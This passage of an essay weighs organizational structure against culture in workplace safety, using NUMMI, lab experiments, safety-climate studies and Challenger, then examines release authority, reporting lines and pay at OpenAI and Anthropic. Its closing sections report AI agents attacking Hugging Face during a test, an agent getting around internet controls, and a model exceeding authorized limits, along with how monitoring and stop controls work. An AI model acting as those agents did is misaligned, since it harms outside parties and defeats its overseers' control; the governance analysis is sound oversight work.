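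| Causes conduct itself | Old conduct partly continues | Conduct changes while the new culture lasts | Can differ in many ways |
| Selects among stable patterns | Small changes may do nothing and larger ones a lot | A big enough push lasts | Settle into one of a few patterns |

People can easily mistake an effect of structure for an effect of culture. Companies that operate in both Australia and Papua New Guinea have told Hopkins that Australians resist rules they see no point in, while workers in Papua New Guinea do whatever they are told. The companies attribute this to national culture, but Hopkins suspects that the workers in Papua New Guinea obey because their jobs are less secure. If he is right, giving them the same job security would make them resist such rules as much as the Australians do.

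### The same workers at a different car plant

The best-known evidence for structure comes from a car factory in Fremont, California. General Motors (GM) closed it in 1982, and two years later it reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota ran the plant. About 85% of the workers NUMMI hired had worked there under GM, and the same union, the United Auto Workers, represented them. Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, compares the two plants:

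| | Under GM | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism | About 25% | 2.5% on average over four years |
| Grievances | Over 700 unresolved at closure | About 30 filed in four years |
| Labor per car | 43 hours (1978) | 21 hours (1986) |
| Job classifications for production workers | Over 80 | 1 |
| Engineers who set work methods | 82 | 0 |

Toyota's car was easier to build, but NUMMI remained much more productive after a correction for differences in product and technology.

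Higher wages can't explain the change, because NUMMI followed the union's national contract and paid only 10 to 30 cents an hour more than other GM plants. It paid no individual performance bonuses. It changed who designed the work, what happened when someone found a problem, and what workers risked by suggesting improvements. Teams wrote their own work standards, which they had to follow to the second. The company promised not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened its survival, so a worker who found a way to save labor didn't endanger a colleague's job. In 1987, when poor sales left the plant with 264 more workers than it needed, it kept them all and gave them training and other projects.

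John Shook, whom Toyota hired to help train the American staff, gives the clearest example of how structure could change conduct. His *How to Change a Culture* (2010) describes the system for stopping the assembly line. Workers signal for help when they can't finish a task correctly, and a team leader comes within about a minute. If they can't fix the problem in time, the line stops. When GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota answered that it meant to give them the obligation to stop it.

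In 1995, at another American company's plant near Detroit, Shook watched a worker fit the wrong part and do nothing about it. The nearest button was about 30 paces away and would have stopped the whole line, and the worker probably would not have liked his supervisor's response. Shook concludes that it is easier to change how people think by changing how they act than the other way around, which is Hopkins's second premise.

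Adler's figures imply that NUMMI rehired about 1,900 of the 5,700 people laid off in 1982, or about a third, so Shook exaggerates when he says that it succeeded with "the exact same workers". Applicants also went through three days of tests, but these probably did not simply remove the troublemakers, because most applicants eventually got in and NUMMI rehired the entire union leadership and several well-known militants.

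Fear of unemployment is a better rival explanation. At the end of 1983, 40% of the displaced workers were still unemployed, and those who had found jobs in other industries earned about 40% less on average. One NUMMI worker told Adler that he thought about the risk of closure every day at work. The union's bargaining chairman, George Nano, replied that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without a similar improvement, because their managers went on as before. The results also lasted, with absenteeism at about 3% in 1991 and over 90% of workers saying they were satisfied.

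NUMMI's attendance policy explains some of the lower absenteeism. The plant gave a written warning after three absences in 90 days, whatever the excuse, and dismissed workers who kept missing work. It had dismissed more than 80 people for this by the time Adler interviewed its managers. The drop in absenteeism caused by this policy is still an effect of structure, but it doesn't show that the workers came to care more about their jobs.

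NUMMI is good evidence that a workforce's habits can change quickly when its conditions change. If the old culture had much force of its own, it should have reappeared when so many of the same people returned to the same building. But Toyota sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators, who brought their own culture along with their production system. Adler thinks the formal system and the trust between workers and managers together sustained the results. We can't tell from this case whether the system would have worked under managers who shouted at people for stopping the line.

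It also fits the idea that culture selects among stable patterns. The plant's two-year closure broke the expectation that any dispute would turn into a fight. Kets suggests that a company with an unhelpful culture may do better to start again at a new site than to adjust its incentives at the old one. That would help explain why managers can know exactly what a better competitor does and still fail to copy it. According to Itoh, Robert Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson attribute this problem partly to a lack of shared understandings.

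NUMMI's record on quality doesn't prove that it was safe. In *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System*, Adler and Goldoftas (1997) report that OSHA cited the plant in 1993 for paying too little attention to ergonomics when it introduced a new model. The next model introduction, two years later, went better. They credit this partly to strong regulators and a strong employee voice, which gave managers a reason to improve safety.

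### Laboratory mergers

An experimenter can give two groups exactly the same incentives, which no company can do. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer created "firms" of two students each. Both students had the same 16 pictures of offices. The manager described eight of them in a set order, and the other student had to pick them out. Both earned more the faster they finished.

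In the first round this took 249 seconds on average. After 20 rounds it took 48 seconds, because each pair had developed its own shorthand. One pair began with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers and ended up calling the picture "PowerPoint." Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling."

The experimenters then merged pairs of firms, with a manager from one firm directing both his old partner and an employee from the other. The average time rose to 130 seconds. Performance got worse in all 11 mergers, which would happen by luck only about once in 2,000 tries if merging made no difference. Groups that had three members from the start were as fast as groups of two, so the extra person didn't cause the slowdown.

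This experiment is clear evidence that shared conventions affect conduct independently of pay. The pairs had the same task and payment scheme but developed different codes because their histories differed. The result supports the selecting role best, since no code was better than another until people with different codes had to work together. Similar confusion could be dangerous in a refinery if two crews used the same nickname for different valves.

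The students also predicted an average time of 69 seconds after the merger, but the actual average was 86. They tended to blame the people from the other firm rather than the clash between the two codes. Accident investigators may make the same mistake when they find that someone misunderstood an instruction.

But the "culture" in this experiment is a set of nicknames. Weber and Camerer call it a metaphor for broader ideas of culture, and the nicknames carry no sense that people ought to act in a certain way. Their effect also faded quickly. In the last five rounds, the merged firms averaged 61 seconds, compared with 52 just before the merger. Nicknames are easier to give up than a belief that reporting a colleague's mistake is disloyal, so the experiment may understate how long a real culture can resist change.

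### Bankers and coin tosses

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested a culture with more moral content. In a 2014 study, they asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss could be worth $20, and nobody could catch a liar. Beforehand, some employees answered questions about their work at the bank, and the others answered questions about topics such as leisure.

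Bankers who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their coin tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported winning 58.2%, which suggests that they misreported about one in six losing tosses as wins. People in other industries didn't become more dishonest when reminded of their jobs. Both groups of bankers had the same incentive to lie, so the researchers concluded that the bank's business culture favored dishonesty.

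In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with a much larger sample on three continents and found no significant effect among bankers. Their result weakened what had looked like good evidence that culture changes conduct even when structure stays fixed. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks worried about their honesty may have refused to take part, which would leave the more honest ones in the sample.

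Both sides could be right about the banks they studied, since cultures differ. But if the effect exists only at some banks, the original result is weak evidence about banking in general. The original effect was also fairly small for a study of that size. Even if it is real, the experiment tests only what bankers do when they think about their jobs, not how they came to associate those jobs with cheating. That association could come from years of paying people for sales, so the experiment can't show that a bank's culture of dishonesty would survive a different pay scheme.

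### Safety climate and injuries

Hundreds of studies have compared workers' ratings of safety climate with injury rates. Meta-analyses, which pool such studies, find a consistent but modest link. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues found a correlation of nearly −0.4 between a work group's shared climate and its accidents and injuries. The correlation was much weaker, well under 0.2 in size, for individual workers' views of the climate.

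In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues sorted studies by whether the injuries happened before or after researchers surveyed the organization's climate. Climate had a correlation of about −0.25 with later injuries and about −0.3 with earlier ones, so injuries predicted climate somewhat better than climate predicted injuries.

If half of all workplaces had a good climate and half had a low injury rate, a correlation of −0.3 would mean that 65% of the workplaces with a good climate had a low injury rate, compared with 35% of the others. A correlation of −0.25 would mean about 62% and 38%.

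The order matters because workers who see colleagues get hurt may reasonably conclude that the company doesn't care about safety, in which case the injuries caused the low climate score. But this can't be the full explanation, because climate also predicts later injuries. The two correlations are also too similar to show that injuries cause climate and not the other way round.

A dangerous workplace could produce both a poor safety climate and injuries. If a company puts off repairs for ten years, people get hurt each year and employees notice the neglect. Climate in year five would then predict injuries in year six even if attitudes did not affect anyone's conduct. This may also help explain the higher correlation for groups, since members of a group usually share a supervisor, a budget and machines.

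Beus and colleagues found that, among the components of safety climate, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries. Hopkins cites a study in which this perception explained more about workers' conduct and accident rates than national values did. But workers judge commitment partly by what management pays for, so a question about commitment may measure how workers see the organization's structure. If so, the correlation would support Hopkins's view without showing that culture has causal force of its own.

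Most of these studies also count ordinary injuries, which can reveal little about the chance of an explosion, as BP's executives learned at Texas City.

### Changing supervisors and changing culture

An experiment can separate causes that surveys can't. In 2002, Dov Zohar, the Israeli psychologist who introduced the idea of safety climate, reported an experiment that tried to change how supervisors behaved. Researchers regularly asked workers about their recent conversations with their supervisors and counted how often these concerned safety. Each supervisor and his manager received his results every week, and the manager used them to make clear that safety was a priority.

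Supervisors in the experimental groups began to talk about safety more often, while those in the control groups didn't change. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores rose. The improvements persisted after the researchers stopped the weekly feedback, although managers had learned to do the interviews themselves and could keep checking.

Zohar started by changing structure rather than workers' attitudes. He gave managers a new measure of their supervisors' performance, and climate improved along with conduct. The experiment therefore supports the view that culture passes on the effect of structure, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a better culture prevents injuries. Workers may have worn earplugs simply because their supervisor now asked about them, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall in injuries depended on the better climate.

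It also shows that a structural change can be small, since nobody's bonus or place on the organization chart had to change. This fits Maslen and Hopkins's view that managers respond to approval as well as money.

Reviews of culture programs are less encouraging. In 2013, Sallie Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of hospital programs to promote a culture of safety, such as team training and ward visits by senior leaders. Many studies reported better survey scores, and some reported less harm to patients, but Weaver's team rated the evidence as weak. The same year, Renata Morello and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found only limited support for any particular program.

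Many of the studies had no control group, so a hospital that improved for other reasons could credit its program. Hospitals also often made several changes at once. A leader who visits a ward every month and pays for the repairs that nurses ask for, for example, has changed both the culture and the budget. The reviews' weak evidence for these programs also doesn't establish that exhortation is useless. Researchers could separate these effects by giving one group of wards a campaign, another the money and authority to fix what staff report, a third both, and a fourth neither. If Baker is right, the campaign alone would do little.

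### The Challenger decision

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. They feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly.

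Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for time to discuss it privately, and one told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers at Thiokol then approved the launch, although the engineers who had argued hardest against it had not changed their minds.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan found that managers had followed NASA's rules for accepting risk. She had expected to find something like managers gambling with other people's lives to keep to a schedule, but she saw no sign that they had knowingly done so.

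Vaughan traced the decision back to 1981, when engineers first found damage to an O-ring after a flight. The design had not allowed for any. They investigated, decided there was still a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved saw a problem they had studied and understood, even though outsiders could see a series of warnings.

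On her account, culture also affected the argument on the night before the launch. NASA's engineers expected technical claims to be backed by numbers. Thiokol's engineers had worrying observations but couldn't prove at what temperature the seals would fail, so even some people who shared their concern thought their argument was weak.

Perrow replied that this understates power and production pressure. He thought managers had used their authority to override engineers who saw the danger. An engineer's view of what counts as proof matters less if his superiors can ignore him. Thiokol also depended on NASA for a large contract, and NASA was considering a second supplier.

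Perrow's account better explains the night before the launch, when managers reversed a recommendation their own engineers had made a few hours earlier. Vaughan's better explains the previous five years, when many of the same engineers had judged damaged seals acceptable. If managers had simply silenced people who knew better, we would expect those engineers to have opposed earlier flights too. Some had become alarmed by the summer of 1985, but the shuttle kept flying with their company's approval.

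Vaughan also thinks structure influences culture. In her account, tight budgets and an ambitious launch schedule shaped what people at NASA came to regard as normal, and the division of work kept some information from the people who needed it. The dispute is partly about whether managers felt the pressure as an order from above or had absorbed it so fully that they no longer noticed it. The answer affects whether giving engineers a veto would help. A veto might have stopped the launch in January 1986, but in 1983 the engineers would probably not have used it.

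Bad analysis contributed too. That night, the engineers compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged, and these included a warm one, so temperature seemed to have little effect. The presidential commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at higher temperatures. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. A complete chart might have persuaded people at NASA, whether Vaughan's or Perrow's account of the agency is right.

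The loss of Columbia in 2003 repeated the pattern of Challenger, with foam instead of O-rings. Many of the people had changed in the 17 years between, so it is hard to blame both accidents on the character of a few managers. But the recurrence doesn't settle the argument between Vaughan and Perrow, because NASA's habits had survived along with the structure behind them. The shuttle program still controlled its own safety oversight.

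### Where leaders' priorities come from

Even if structure produces culture, somebody has to choose the structure. Toyota and GM sold cars in the same country, and at Fremont they dealt with the same union and paid nearly the same wages. GM employed 82 engineers to tell workers how to do their jobs, while Toyota had the workers write the standards themselves. The companies presumably chose differently because their leaders believed different things about workers.

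Shook describes a dispute in which such beliefs came first, and people argued from them to a rule about who had authority over hiring. NUMMI's managers wanted production supervisors to help choose their own team members. Toyota's personnel managers in Japan objected because they thought an employee should belong to the company and not depend on the goodwill of his immediate boss. The managers in California had the final say and included the supervisors.

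Hopkins replies that leaders' priorities depend on outside pressure, such as demands from politicians, the public and regulators that trains run on time. On this view, a chief executive's values are another means by which structure affects conduct.

Hopkins's reply is convincing for railways but less so for Toyota and GM, which faced similar pressures in the American market and responded differently. He could plausibly say that Toyota's leaders had learned their approach under different pressures in Japan, since the company's concern for job security followed a bitter strike over layoffs in 1950. But the leaders kept their priorities for decades and took them to another country, and a value that lasts so long after the pressure that created it has some force of its own.

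Outside pressure also depends partly on values. Hopkins lists public opinion as one of these pressures, and people have to care about railway deaths before they demand that somebody prevent them. Tracing causes further back therefore doesn't show that either structure or culture is the final cause.

Two statistical studies have examined how much individual leaders matter, though neither measured safety. In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers who moved from one large American company to another and found that part of the variation in companies' investment and borrowing was associated with the individual manager. This suggests that leaders bring their own priorities, but boards may hire a bold manager because they already want bold decisions. In 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce addressed this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons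 such as death or illness. They found little sign that company policy changed more than usual afterwards, which is closer to what Hopkins would expect.

Someone who wants to prevent accidents mainly needs to know which of the causes they can change. A regulator can fine a company but can't choose its chief executive's values. A board can choose the chief executive, so the candidates' values matter a great deal to it. Employees can usually do neither, though a union may be able to bargain for the right to stop work.

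### How much of the claim survives

The weak claim, that structure can contribute to accidents alongside culture, is easy to defend. Vaughan's account of Challenger is consistent with it, since she too attributes the disaster partly to budgets and schedules.

The strong claim that structure largely determines culture needs qualification. NUMMI and Zohar's experiment show that conduct and attitudes can follow a change in structure, sometimes quickly. But the laboratory mergers show that groups with the same incentives can develop different conventions, and the model of the two workers shows that the same bonus can support both careful and careless conduct. Structure determines what people do when incentives favor one kind of conduct strongly enough. Otherwise, conduct also depends on history and expectations, and nobody has measured how many real workplaces are like this.

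The practical claim that structure is the part people can change on purpose holds up best, but it shouldn't rule out appeals. In the middle range of bonuses, an appeal could have a lasting effect even if the bonus stays the same. If two workers on a $3,000 bonus both skip the checks, a meeting that convinces each that the other will start checking is enough to get both to check, and afterwards neither gains by skipping them again. At $1,500, the same meeting would fail, because each would skip the checks to save effort even if he fully trusted his colleague to do them.

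Before paying for a culture campaign, a company could ask whether people would want to keep up the new conduct once everyone had adopted it. Nurses might keep reporting mistakes if they saw colleagues doing the same and managers fixing the causes, but they would soon stop if each report still led to a reprimand.

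## Who decides, who reports to whom and who is paid for what at AI developers

Staff at an AI developer are more likely to keep reporting dangers if someone has the power to act on their reports and no strong reason to ignore them. Outsiders know a fair amount about who has that power at OpenAI and Anthropic, and what incentives they have. OpenAI negotiated its present structure with two state attorneys general, and its directors have testified about it in court. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Outsiders know much less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

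### Release authority

Release authority is the recognized power to approve, delay or stop the training or deployment of an AI model. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee holds some of this authority. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, it was initially meant to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that it would be able to delay launches.

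In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on several conditions. A committee of the foundation's board can approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release. On these questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) goes through the conditions and cites the relevant paragraphs of the agreements. It isn't neutral, because it was written by lawyers and advocates who think the restructuring was a major loss for the public.

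The committee can stop the work, which is one of the main criteria for an independent technical authority, but it meets the other criteria less well. OpenAI writes its own safety requirements, chiefly in its Preparedness Framework, though the committee can demand extra safeguards. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its rights, or explained what it counts as "safety and security". If OpenAI treats a decision about how to train a model as a research question, the committee may have no say.

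OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be" reviewed with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. It doesn't explain when this review and oversight are required, or who makes the final decision without them.

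OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are good enough. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European law. According to Not For Private Gain, the second framework leaves out that responsibility and mostly covers models that customers use. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the second framework, so the Preparedness Framework, which assigns authority more clearly, has less legal force.

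Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

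The committee therefore has a member, Christiano, who has the expertise to question the company's engineers and says openly that the industry is not on track to make the risk acceptable. The government loses some of that expertise. He remains an adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

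Anthropic's public documents don't give any outside body a comparable right to approve releases. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The report doesn't mention any power for the committee to stop a release. Narasimhan should know something about testing dangerous products before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher who could easily check what the company's engineers tell him.

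### Safety reporting lines

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the change would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company builds and launches models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that the head of ethics and the chief futurist left around the same time.

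The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

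The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes the main change, which made a different senior person responsible for each kind of risk. The two accounts differ mostly over whether specialists with separate leaders still make up a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, now works on AI systems that improve themselves.

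It matters more whether anyone combines the specialists' findings. Suppose a model falls just short of the danger thresholds for both hacking and biology. Each specialist might approve it, even though its hacking skills could help someone get around the safeguards on its knowledge of biology. Jain could look for such combinations, but she also runs the rest of the safety department.

There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement, since specialists who work beside the engineers see problems earlier, and a central team's warnings can become easy to ignore. BP did something similar after Deepwater Horizon, but gave its safety experts a separate reporting line. OpenAI's safety reporting line leads to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. If researchers want to start a training run and Jain objects, Glaese may have to answer for both the delay and the danger. Her job doesn't require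 her to side with Jain, though she may well do so.

OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams. One, called superalignment, studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and the other worked on the company's readiness for such systems. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that other teams had taken over some of this research. Jan Leike, who had led superalignment, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he called for a "cultural change". Hopkins's view that culture follows structure suggests he should have asked for a budget and a veto instead.

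Reporting lines do little good if people are afraid to use them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had warned colleagues that some new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand or control. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking technical secrets to an outside safety researcher and had them unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their messages to disappear.

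After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said it had found a serious breach of trust and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the researchers warned the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because most of their colleagues can't see the evidence either.

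Less is public about whom Anthropic's safety staff report to. Its prospectus lists culture among the company's core advantages and describes a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which capability and safety reinforce each other, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But a company needs someone with the authority to choose when the two conflict, for instance when a safer model would be less useful or reach customers three months later. Anthropic concedes that this can happen. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

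### Ownership and pay

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But the two boards have almost the same members, so the directors largely supervise themselves. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general had required a second such director by late October, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet this condition, since he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

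The foundation also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. A 1% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation about $2 billion on paper, compared with the $1 billion or more it planned in March to spend over the following year. The foundation has no shareholders, but its directors might still hesitate to delay a profitable model if they see it mainly as a source of grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

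Anthropic has five kinds of shares, which separate votes from money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains most of them:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, investors and the public | 49.9% on ordinary matters, all together |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% on ordinary matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
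| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on ordinary matters |

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their single share. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. To dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, they would have to elect directors willing to do it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

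This gives more power to employees who keep less of the money. They may still want the share price to rise, since their chosen charities would receive more.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. Its audit and compensation committees are fully independent.

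Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. It sold 956 million shares and the founders sold more than 23 million, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives the company's market value at the end of the first day as about $1.3 trillion.

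Each founder held about 240 million shares, including some stock options and shares not yet received, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. Together they sold about 1.4% of their holdings. Dario Amodei's total pay in 2025 was $17.96 million, much of it in shares and options. His base salary rose from $654,167 to $1.38 million in July 2026, Financial Express reports. A 1% fall in the share price would cost him about $200 million, or 145 years of his new salary. A safety bonus based on his salary would have almost no effect on his finances, though other managers might still learn from it what he valued.

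The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares' value, according to The Straits Times. The pledge may have little effect on how much risk they accept, because it reduces their potential gains and losses by the same proportion. In the earlier product launch example, shareholders could gain 10% or lose everything, so they would accept up to a 9% chance of losing everything. A founder with $20 billion in shares would gain $2 billion or lose $20 billion. If he keeps a fifth of the money and doesn't care about the rest, he gains $0.4 billion or loses $4 billion, and would still accept a 9% risk.

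The pledge matters if he has something else to lose. If a disaster would also destroy a reputation he values at $4 billion, the pledge lowers his threshold from 7.7% (2/26) to 4.8% (0.4/8.4). If he cares about the charities' money as much as his own, the pledge makes no difference.

Founders with a majority of votes can resist shareholders who want faster growth. But Anthropic also faces pressure from its suppliers. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reports that the company has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly over seven to ten years, that is $25–36 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September. Anthropic could afford a short pause in sales, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing, but a long pause would be very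 expensive.

OpenAI is still private, so it doesn't have to publish what its executives earn or what their bonuses depend on. It may go public as early as 2027, which would require it to disclose more about their pay.

Founder control can also protect a company from shareholders who want more safety. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. The public can look up who votes at these parent companies, but not who can stop a particular AI model. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in July, but we can't tell from the grade how much of the problem lies in xAI's ownership.

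### Resources for safety work

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. AI companies' computing power grows quickly, so a fixed amount soon becomes a smaller share of the total. If a company with 100 chips sets aside 20 for safety and later has 1,000 chips, those 20 are only 2% of the total. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the promise. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI has never published how much the team received.

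*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. This differs from a commitment to safety research because OpenAI uses the computing power to watch its models while they run. The monitoring may be easier to keep up, since its overhead grows automatically with the work it covers. But a manager who urgently needs computing power can see how much he would free up by switching the monitoring off. If monitoring adds 20 units to every 100 units of work, doing without it would let him do a fifth more work with the same chips.

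OpenAI said it would put more computing power into understanding how its systems reason, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company didn't say how much.

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge's coverage of Musk's lawsuit against the company (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The count includes people who design everyday guardrails and investigate misuse, so we can't tell from it how many study catastrophic risks. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but there is no comparable public count of its safety staff. Even if there were, the two companies might define safety work differently.

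The Safety and Security Committee seems to have the fewest resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. The company must give the foundation the people and money it reasonably needs, but the agreement on this is secret. NASA's safety staff often accepted what the shuttle program told them because the program had better data. Christiano's knowledge should help with this, but he can't check hundreds of experiments alone.

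### Whether anyone has used these powers

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Altman had helped design the structure under which the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and at least two of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

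The board had real formal power but couldn't withstand opposition from almost everyone whose money was at stake. The case is not a clean test of safety authority, since the board did not give a safety reason for its decision. However, former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit about their concerns over OpenAI's safety processes (Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). A judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026.

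The trial also produced the best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. We don't know which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted, or whether the committee asked only for delays that managers would accept anyway.

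| Decision | Who made it, where known |
|---|---|
| Dismissing Altman, November 2023 | OpenAI's board |
| Two formal requests to delay a model, by May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee |
| Letting a suspicious test continue, June 2026 | OpenAI, after its incident responders advised that stopping was not required |
| Pausing some OpenAI training, August 2026 | Not known |
| Pausing some Anthropic tests and training, August 2026 | Not known |
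| Pausing OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Not known |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not known |

The June decision came two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. It isn't clear whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. A committee of part-time directors can delay a release that managers bring to it, but it can't stop a test it doesn't know about. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. How much Control Room helps will depend on who may use it and whether they have to ask a research manager first.

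In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on training intended to prepare its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Glaese said the affected work could not continue until it met the new safety requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). She was clearly involved, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

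OpenAI stopped more work in late September, after an agent got around its internet controls. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered training, testing and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, but again did not say who decided.

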